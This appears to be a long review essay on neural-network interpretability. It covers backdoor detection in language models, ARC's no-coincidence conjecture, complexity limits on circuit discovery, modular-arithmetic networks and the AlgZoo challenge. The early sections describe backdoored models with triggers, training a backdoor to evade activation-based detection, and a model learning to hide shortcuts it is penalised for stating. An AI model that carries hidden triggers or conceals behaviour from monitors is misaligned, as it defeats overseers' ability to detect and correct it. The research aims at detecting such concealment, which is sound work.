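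Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use an approach much like distillation in the defence game. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to match the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then look for new prompts on which the two models' activity differs most.

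The method also reacts to prompts related to the trigger, so a defender can find clues without guessing it exactly. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups of prompts are at the top of the list, against 0.01 for a random order. For a model whose trigger was a fixed deployment tag, it scored 0.34. The test was somewhat favourable to the method because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they would expect any large collection to contain such groups.

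Attempts to hide a backdoor from such methods have often weakened it, though not for every behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep their activity on ordinary prompts close to that of a clean model. Backdoors meant to stop the model refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint. Backdoors that made its answers negative in tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the extra training had badly damaged.

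Once researchers know a backdoor's trigger, they can investigate how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Ablating certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. Researchers can find and test parts of these backdoors one at a time, as the kludge comparison predicts.

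## Whether ordinary training could produce an obfuscated network

A network of ordinary size may have room for an obfuscated program, but some process would have to put it there. The argument that ordinary training could not do so has three premises. First, nobody in ordinary training has a secret to keep, so nothing pushes the network towards concealment. Second, gradient descent finds only what it can reach through a series of small improvements, and a partly built cryptographic scheme doesn't improve the network's performance. Third, a network that performs far better than chance must do so for some reason, which researchers can look for. All three premises have some merit, but they also have gaps.

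### Concealment without anyone to conceal

ARC is concerned that a model could develop hidden behaviour that nobody planted. In deceptive alignment, a model reasons about how developers are training it and performs well until it encounters a clue that training is over. ARC treats that clue as a backdoor trigger and the training process as the attacker.

Many different networks would perform well in training, and nobody can say which of them gradient descent will reach. ARC therefore assumes the worst and models training as an attacker, without implying that training has intentions. ARC acknowledges that an attacker who can choose anything always wins, but that any limit theorists place on the attacker might not apply to real training.

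Training limits how common a bad behaviour can be. Suppose a network has a billion weights and learns from about a billion examples. If it responds badly to one input in a million, training will include about a thousand such inputs and correct the behaviour, but if it responds badly to one in a trillion, training will probably include none. Any bad behaviour that survives should therefore be so rare that a defender with unlimited time could win the defence game against it. The defender would win by training new models on the suspect model's answers, but ARC doubts that this method would work on deceptive alignment. The trigger would not be random, and whatever made the first model deceptive could easily make the new models deceptive too.

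A rare behaviour may still be easy to read in the weights, so the attack that defeats every feasible defender relies on obfuscation as well as rarity. It starts from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The attacker "punctures" the function, which lets them change its output at a single point, and then obfuscates the circuit so that nobody can tell whether it contains a change. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since most networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who study them.

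This only weakly supports the second half of the phrase. People have not managed to read most trained networks, but that would also be true if the networks were kludges that took more work to understand. ARC gives a good reason to expect rare exceptions, but much less reason to expect that they have anything like cryptographic protection.

A training signal that rewarded concealment would be a better reason to expect obfuscation. Developers can create one by accident. If they penalise a model for openly stating that it is taking a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Training a network to look harmless under a particular interpretability tool would also favour networks on which the tool gives misleading results. Neither kind of pressure leads directly to cryptography, but both could make a network harder to interpret than it needs to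 be to perform well.

### What gradient descent fails to learn

Gradient descent needs partly correct solutions to score better than completely wrong ones, and in a parity problem they don't. Someone secretly picks some of the d bits in an input, and the correct label is "odd" or "even" depending on how many of the picked bits are 1. A learner that has identified every picked bit except one will still be right on exactly half of all inputs, the same as with any other wrong guess, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is getting close.

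Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent any parity of d bits. Even so, the networks learned less well as d grew, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

To explain this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how much the gradient depends on which parity is correct. For a set H of candidate functions that are uncorrelated with one another, they proved that

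Var ≤ G² / |H|,

where Var is the variance of the gradient across the candidates, |H| is the number of candidates, and G measures how sharply the network's output responds to its weights. There are 2ᵈ parities of d bits. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer is typically no larger than about G/33,000, and with 100 bits it is no larger than about G/10¹⁵. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so building a deeper or wider network doesn't get around it.

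Other algorithms can solve this problem easily, because each labelled example is a linear equation about which bits were picked, and slightly more than d examples are usually enough to identify them. The problem becomes hard for every known method when some of the labels are wrong. This version, called noisy parity, is closely related to the noisy equations on which Jain and colleagues based their obfuscation scheme. Gradient descent therefore does poorly on a problem much easier than the ones cryptographers rely on.

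The difficulty depends on how many bits the secret involves. If it involves 3 of 100 bits, there are 161,700 possibilities, which gradient descent can manage. If it involves 50, there are about 10²⁹. Feedback on intermediate steps also makes learning easier. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several pictures of slanted lines and trained them to output the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on the final answer learned slowly, and when there were enough pictures, they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the slope of each line needed only 2,500 steps. Text often spells out intermediate steps, so a language model might learn procedures that it could never have found from final answers alone.

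*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) raises a more general objection. It proves that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a network trained by gradient descent can learn it too, provided that the network has the right starting weights and sees one example at a time. Parities without noise are one such class. The starting weights don't contain the answer, but they are constructed so that the training steps carry out the efficient algorithm.

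This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs. The gradient from a single example contains information about that example's label, and a specially built network can exploit it. Averaging over many examples removes this advantage. For a learner that averages m examples at each step, Abbe and Sandon proved that

error ≥ ½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^¼.

Here σ is the amount of random noise in the gradients, J is the total size of the gradients when the labels are meaningless, and CP measures how well one function in the class predicts another; it equals 2⁻ᵈ for parities. When m is 1, the last factor is about 1 and the bound rules out very little. When m is a trillion and d is 100, that factor is about a thousandth, so the error must stay close to ½ unless J/σ is large.

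Abbe and Sandon's positive result means that nobody can prove a general limit on gradient descent without restricting the starting weights, the batch size or something else. We can infer little from it about ordinary training, which starts from random weights and averages over batches. They conjecture that the limits apply again when the starting weights are random. A person could deliberately construct the special weights, but that person would then hold a secret.

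The premise's weakness is that these theorems concern tasks whose correct answers are cryptographic, and most of the tasks that developers set are not like that. Obfuscated programs can also do ordinary tasks, and a network could likewise learn to do one in a way that nobody can read. The parity results make it very unlikely that training would find a particular cryptographic function by chance, but they don't show that what training does find will be legible.

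### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. By the same intuition, something about a trained network's structure should explain why it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would.

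The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the intuition into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking procedure V that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, π, such that:

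- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

To see why P would be a coincidence, take n = 5, so that the circuit has 15 bits. An input that ends in five zeros has ten free bits, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that ends in five zeros. We should expect about 32 hits, and the chance of none is

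(1 − 1/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ e⁻³²,

or about one in 100 trillion. In general the chance is about e to the power of −2ⁿ.

Even if each circuit is very unlikely to have property P by chance, some will have it if there are enough circuits. In the design that the conjecture suggests, a circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate is one of 40,320 kinds. When n is 5, there are more than e¹³⁰⁰ circuits, so many will have P by chance. When n is 20, there are at most about e¹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and each has a chance of roughly e⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. No circuit of that size should have P by chance, so any that has it presumably does for a reason.

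Sometimes the reason is obvious, as when a circuit flips every bit and so turns five final zeros into five final ones. An explanation can also be much weaker than a proof. Suppose that a circuit with n = 5 leaves its first five bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other ten. The first five bits no longer matter, which leaves only 32 cases, each with a 1 in 32 chance of a hit, and the chance of no hits rises to more than a third. Because many circuits of this kind have property P, V has to accept "the first five bits are left alone" as an explanation, even though many others lack the property.

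This tolerance makes the conjecture believable. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever no input satisfies some easily checked condition, there is a short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists and the researchers who proposed the conjecture think this is false. With the weaker requirement, V only has to detect some structure that a random circuit would be unlikely to have. The exact figure of 99% was chosen for convenience. Hilton, who also worked on the defence game, thinks a stricter version is plausible, in which V may accept only a tiny share of random circuits but can take much longer to check them.

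### The evidence for the conjecture

Nobody appears to have settled the conjecture. ARC formulated it in 2023 and later said it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. Dunbar and Aaronson still treat it as open in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025).

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the conjecture's proponents acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists expect it to be false. They also report that when they randomly generated small circuits with property P, they could immediately see the structure responsible. This evidence is limited because the conjecture concerns what happens as circuits grow.

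One critic in that discussion argued that most true mathematical statements have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, a program might happen to stop after exactly 100 steps. The proponents reply that such facts aren't surprising enough to need a reason. Among 1,024 possibilities that each have a 1% chance, about ten should come true. The conjecture covers only coincidences too extreme to expect even once among all the circuits available. This is a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't show that every extreme coincidence has a short explanation.

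Dunbar and Aaronson want to restate the conjecture for neural networks. For that they need random networks that behave like random functions, since otherwise a striking pattern in the outputs may not be a coincidence. They show that whether very wide random networks do so depends on the simple function σ that each neuron applies. Let k be the correlation between the network's internal values on two different inputs. Each layer changes it to

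C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / (average of σ²),

where the numbers aᵢ describe the shape of σ, and a₀ is its average output when its input follows a bell curve. For ReLU neurons, C(0) = 1/π, or about 0.32. Two unrelated inputs therefore become noticeably similar after one layer, and they grow more alike with each further layer. If the average output is zero, C(0) is zero as well and the correlation fades away exponentially with depth. Subtracting about 0.4 from the output of every ReLU neuron is enough to achieve this.

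Dunbar and Aaronson propose neural networks as a new test case for the conjecture, with a different rare property: no input in a chosen set makes all the outputs negative. This brings the conjecture one step closer to real AI systems, but the networks are untrained, and for most choices of σ their width has to grow exponentially with their depth.

They take a proof of the conjecture, along with an accurate V, as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, and a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. The second inference seems too strong. The conjecture requires an explanation for every circuit with property P, so a few strange circuits of each size could refute it. Such a refutation would show that inscrutable circuits exist, but not that they are common or that gradient descent tends to find them.

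### Explanations that nobody can find

Even a proof of the conjecture would leave a large gap in the argument, because it would show only that an explanation exists, not that anyone could find it. An obfuscated copy of Z, the program that always outputs 0, has a short explanation consisting of the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. Anyone with that information can rerun the obfuscator, get the same scrambled code and conclude that it always outputs 0. Without that information, no feasible computation can even rule out that the code hides a secret password. Every obfuscated program could have a short explanation of this kind and still be just as hard to understand.

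People might also find an explanation but be unable to understand it. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that a computer can use, for instance to estimate the risk of rare failures. It isn't looking for readable ones, because it thinks the structures that matter for safety may not be readable. Its best guess is that an explanation would be a model of the network's internal activity, including learned facts such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Such an explanation could be about as long as the network. That would fit Lillicrap and Kording's view, and mechanistic interpretability as most researchers practise it would still have failed.

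Rare behaviour is a further problem. The coincidence that needs explaining in a trained network is its low average error, which one bad response in a trillion hardly affects. An explanation could therefore account for the low error and omit the bad response. It would help with rare behaviour only if someone could use it to notice when the network was producing an answer in a way the explanation didn't cover.

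### How hard it is to find a circuit

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether finding explanations is feasible. Given a network, an input and a number u, the problem is to decide whether some set of at most u neurons produces the same output on that input when everything else is removed. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

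Their proof turns a known hard problem into a question about a network. Suppose someone has a list of people and friendships and wants to know whether some k people are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. They set the weights so that it contains a working circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

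neurons exactly when such a group exists. For three mutual friends, the circuit has three friendship neurons, three person neurons and the two extra ones, making eight. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast method for finding groups of friends, which nobody has and few experts expect.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't solve the problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no feasible method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as the user likes in percentage terms. This doesn't rule out a guarantee of, say, at most twice the smallest size. Under standard assumptions, any feasible method must also fail in more than a small number of cases.

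*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends these results to many other problems, such as finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Most of these problems are also hard, even in shallow networks. Finding a circuit is harder still if it must match the network on every possible input. This may help explain why circuits that look faithful in tests sometimes fail on other inputs.

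These strong theorems describe only the worst case. They show that some networks defeat any feasible method, but the networks in the proofs have weights that someone chose to encode a puzzle, and gradient descent may never produce one like them. Even the result about methods with few errors allows the exceptions to be a tiny share of all possible networks. Cryptographers need much more than worst-case hardness, because an obfuscation scheme is useless unless nearly every program it produces is hard to analyse.

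Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume an easier case. They accept that such networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far points the other way, since existing methods often disagree and find unfaithful circuits. But these failures could have other causes, such as the small gradients that may have hurt one method on planted circuits. Other problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. The request about a single input can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs handle reasonably well despite its worst-case hardness.

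Researchers can also settle for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it needs, even if other neurons in it are unnecessary. They can find such a circuit quickly by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC finds roughly this kind of circuit, which would explain why its circuits are often useful but contain unnecessary parts. Interpretability researchers rarely need the smallest circuit, just as Thompson and Layzell didn't need the smallest possible account of their chip.

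The theorems show that, contrary to a common assumption, complete access to a network doesn't by itself make explanations easy to find. Researchers can run any experiment they like, but the number of possible experiments grows too fast. This is true of any large network, however it came about, so the difficulty of finding circuits is as much a reason to expect slow progress on a kludge as it is a sign of obfuscation.

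### The training record as a key

ARC suggests that if a trained network did turn out to be obfuscated, its training history might expose what was hidden, just as the attacker's secret key would expose the backdoor in ARC's proof. The victim of an attack usually lacks the key, which the attacker can destroy, but developers run the training themselves and can keep whatever records they want.

A full record would include the starting weights, the examples in the order the program used them, and the weights at each step. For plain gradient descent, the final weights are

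w_T = w₀ − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where w₀ is the starting weights, η is the step size and gₜ is the gradient at step t. Each gradient comes from particular examples, so anyone with the record can trace every change in every weight to the data behind it. If the model has a hidden behaviour, some of those steps created it. The parity results offer some encouragement here, because they suggest that gradient descent can't easily assemble a complicated mechanism unless earlier versions of it were already useful. An intermediate version of the network might then show a simpler form of the mechanism, as the ancestor of Thompson's circuit did.

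Comparing a training record to a key has an important weakness. Someone who knows how an obfuscated program was made has the original plain program and a guarantee that the two behave identically. Training starts from random weights, so its record contains no plain version of the finished network. Rerunning the training would prove where the weights came from but wouldn't explain what they do. A key is also short and comes with a known way to use it, whereas a training record can be far larger than the network, and nobody has a general method for reading one.

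ARC therefore says only that the record may help. It proposes a version of the defence game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, and suggests studying such variants both experimentally and theoretically. For example, researchers could plant hidden behaviours by ordinary training, then give one group of auditors only the final weights and another group the full record as well. If the record works like a key, the second group should find behaviours that the first group would miss no matter how long it worked.

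## Small trained networks and what it takes to explain one fully

Networks trained on simple arithmetic offer the best chance of a complete explanation, because researchers know the task exactly and can often run the network on every input. One group worked out the algorithm of a network with over 200,000 weights, while another got stuck on a network with 432. Size clearly doesn't explain the difference, but the tasks differed, and so did how much each group expected an explanation to account for.

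### Addition by rotation

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but it did badly on the rest until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose to nearly 100%, a late, sudden improvement that researchers call grokking.

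The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, so that a becomes (cos wa, sin wa) and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Find the point for the sum with identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.
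4. Repeat this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and add up the scores.

The network needs several frequencies because wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one on a single circle. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's.

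A formula of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those outputs with the formula's, the error on new pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Whatever the explanation left out therefore did not help the network on this task.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could also watch it form. They tested saved versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and then without them. The rotation mechanism grew gradually while the network still seemed to be relying on memory. Accuracy jumped only later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. This supports Saphra's case for studying training, although the researchers first had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to look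 for in earlier versions.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, changed one part of the design and seemed to get a different algorithm. Step 2 above requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could only average the points for a and b. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

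The midpoint's direction depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of slices, and called the earlier method the Clock.

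If a network uses the Pizza, its scores should be multiplied by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For each of three circles in the fixed-attention network, a formula with that factor explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with only one circle left in place to 91.4% with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, which fits the Clock.

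Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can switch a network from one algorithm to another, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of an algorithm at once. That would make even this simple task degenerate, like the lobster's stomach rhythm, in that different mechanisms can produce the same output.

Similar disagreements arose over other operations. Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, and so is the set of all ways to shuffle a list, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the rotation account to groups in general. They proposed that a network represents each shuffle as a matrix and combines two shuffles by multiplying their matrices. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained in the same way and found that they instead sorted shuffles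 into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first item to third place.

### Whether the explanation is unique

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that these accounts describe one method at different levels of detail. It compares the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number in the range belongs to both cosets.

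Trained networks seem to do this approximately. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the correct answer. This works even when the modulus is prime and has no useful exact cosets. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and networks of several designs followed that pattern.

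In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group as a single shape. In both models the shape was a flat disc, as expected for a Pizza. A Clock would have produced a circle. Across 703 trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable in this respect, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that received the two numbers separately, rather than added or averaged, formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of that surface.

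The best-known explanation of a trained network may have been wrong about an intermediate step, even though it predicted the outputs well and passed its ablation tests. Two explanations can both fit a model well where researchers have measured and differ elsewhere, even if, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, how well an explanation fits is well defined.

The unification is also incomplete. The two 2025 papers share most of their authors, so they don't independently confirm each other. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks also produced different patterns of output scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means the scores depend less on the gap between a and b, the fixed-attention network was at 0.17 and the other at 0.85. Whether two such networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the method they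 say the networks share to a standard search procedure that programmers can code in different ways.

Networks that learn to add show much the same degeneracy as the stomach circuit. They share a general method but vary in the details, such as which frequencies they use. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of periodic features and trigonometric identities even in a network that answers by generating images. This recurrence is some evidence against the kludge comparison.

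Work on modular multiplication suggests that a network can look tangled because of how it is analysed. Networks that learn this task seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which made their method look less interpretable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because they were analysed with frequencies suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the numbers are arranged by these exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups.

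### Predicting accuracy without sampling

Nanda and colleagues judged their explanation by how much variation it accounted for and by ablation. The Alignment Research Center wants a stricter test, in which an explanation must let someone work out how well the network performs.

The ordinary way to measure accuracy is to run the network on random inputs. If its true accuracy is p, the expected squared error after N runs is

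p(1 − p)/N.

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 10,000 sampled runs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. Sampling works on any network, however opaque, but it does not explain why the network has that accuracy.

A mechanistic estimate deduces the figure from the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how this differs from sampling with a program that takes n bits. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that the program's average output is 0, but someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing yet known about the program's structure connects those inputs to the others. To raise the estimate, someone has to find the reason for the pattern.

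ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling with the same compute, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's own length. This is close to the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC requires the explanation to help with randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply state the answer.

ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling on every network would far surpass it on networks with a lot of structure, especially for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows that the disaster requires these three independent conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. In the talk *Low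 probability estimation*, a researcher on an earlier project of this kind reports that methods using a network's internals beat plain sampling.

ARC's other test, surprise accounting, asks how much of a coincidence the network's performance remains once someone has the explanation. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with probability p costs log₂(1/p):

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

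The first term counts everything that had to "work out" for the explanation to hold. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the 256 possible inputs contribute one bit each. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, but it makes "true" the more likely output, which lowers the total to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact opposite of the other, so one of them must always be true. Checking that the gates match up this way takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the output.

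By this measure, someone fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied. A long list of special cases therefore doesn't count as understanding unless the network itself is such a list.

### From 10 weights to 432

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC complained that researchers had worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

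| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best handmade version | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Over 99.99% | 100% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | None that matches sampling |

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. In the handmade version for two numbers, the neurons h₁ and h₂ start at zero. When a number x arrives, they become

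h₁ ← max(0, x − h₁ + h₂) and h₂ ← max(0, −x + h₁ − h₂),

with both updates using the old values. At the end, the first position scores h₁ − h₂ and the second scores h₂ − h₁.

If the inputs are 3 and 1, the hidden state after the 3 is (3, 0). When the 1 arrives, the first neuron gets 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0, and the second gets −1 + 3 = 2. The state is now (0, 2), and the scores are −2 and 2. The network picks the second position, which is correct because it holds the smaller number. This always works because the first position's score is the second number minus the first, and the second position's score is the first number minus the second.

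The trained 10-weight network is an untidy version of this. Once its neurons are rescaled, its weights have the same signs as the handmade ones but different sizes. The gap between its two scores is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, where the positive coefficients a₁ and a₂ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to guarantee the right answer. In the other two the coefficients must be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network should therefore fail only when the two numbers are nearly tied, at a rate of

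1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate, and it took a handful of calculations instead of tens of thousands of runs. ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions accounts for 4, and the two near-matches account for 22. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply about that much selection, though it did not measure this.

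Checking regions one by one becomes infeasible in deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight network, ARC found approximate symmetries that let one calculation cover several regions. ARC considers this network more or less fully understood, though it is less sure of this one.

That approach also fails on the network with 432 weights, so ARC looked for features. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit, and their values always add up to the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the network reads 2, 5 and 3, the two neurons' values are (0, 2), then (2, 3), then (5, 0), which add up to 2, 5 and 5.

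Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but with one recent number left out of the maximum. Such features are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC's handmade version computes such a feature for all ten positions.

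The account covers only those five neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. Even the five descriptions are approximate, and the errors matter more for more complicated neurons. A rigorous proof would be even harder because it would have to allow for the worst-case effect of every small interaction. ARC says its understanding is still incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

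### Attempts since January 2026

ARC published the 432-weight network as a challenge, and Keane took it up on the forum LessWrong. Keane found that the network gets every answer right if all the input numbers except the two largest are set to zero, so its errors must come from the smaller numbers disturbing a mechanism that otherwise works. Keane also found that ablating almost any neuron hurts performance, and that the calculation becomes linear once you know which neurons are at zero at each step. But Keane learned those patterns by watching the network run. A mechanistic estimate would require deducing from the weights how often each pattern occurs.

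ARC moved on to networks with random weights. It predicts their average output by passing means, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer. This matched sampling in tests, and ARC later launched a contest to improve the method. But random networks have no learned structure to explain, and these don't reuse their weights. ARC expects recurrent networks, which do reuse them, to be much harder even when random, because repeating the same step can let unusual structure build up. ARC does not appear to have announced a solution for the 432-weight network by mid-November 2026.

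AI systems may change how fast this research goes. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its researchers already rely heavily on AI and want to automate as much of their work as they can. He thinks it very likely that neural networks have good explanations. He sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

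### What the failure looks like

An analyst should find nothing to start from in an obfuscated program. In the 432-weight network, ARC explained five neurons, using each to help explain the next, before the connections became too dense and the approximations too rough. Thompson's chip similarly ranged from cells that clearly mattered to a corner where no single cell had a detectable effect. On this evidence, the network is much more like a kludge than an obfuscated program.

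Alternatively, the dense part may be simpler than it looks. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed just as complicated until someone reordered the numbers. ARC mostly described its network one neuron at a time. Nobody has found a comparable reordering for the task of finding the second-largest number, and there may not be one. Addition and multiplication have exact symmetries that a network can use, and the networks that learn them make almost no mistakes. The 432-weight network is wrong about one time in 21. An explanation of its accuracy also has to account for those mistakes, which can take many more forms than a correct solution can.

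The trained network may also have too few neurons to work in an orderly way. ARC's tidy design needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16, so some of its neurons may have to combine work that a larger network could keep separate. This weakens ARC's argument that, because language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, fully explaining AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for fully explaining them. A language model might have enough neurons to find the second-largest number in a more orderly way, although it might still have too few for any of the many other things it does.

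Many researchers would reply that hardly anyone needs this much understanding. They can measure the network's accuracy in seconds, and they already know which neurons to edit to change how it tracks the maximum. Thompson and Layzell were able to argue that long-term faults were unlikely even though they didn't know how their circuit measured time. ARC partly agrees. It cares more about matching sampling than about full understanding, and thinks that partial success could bring practical benefits.

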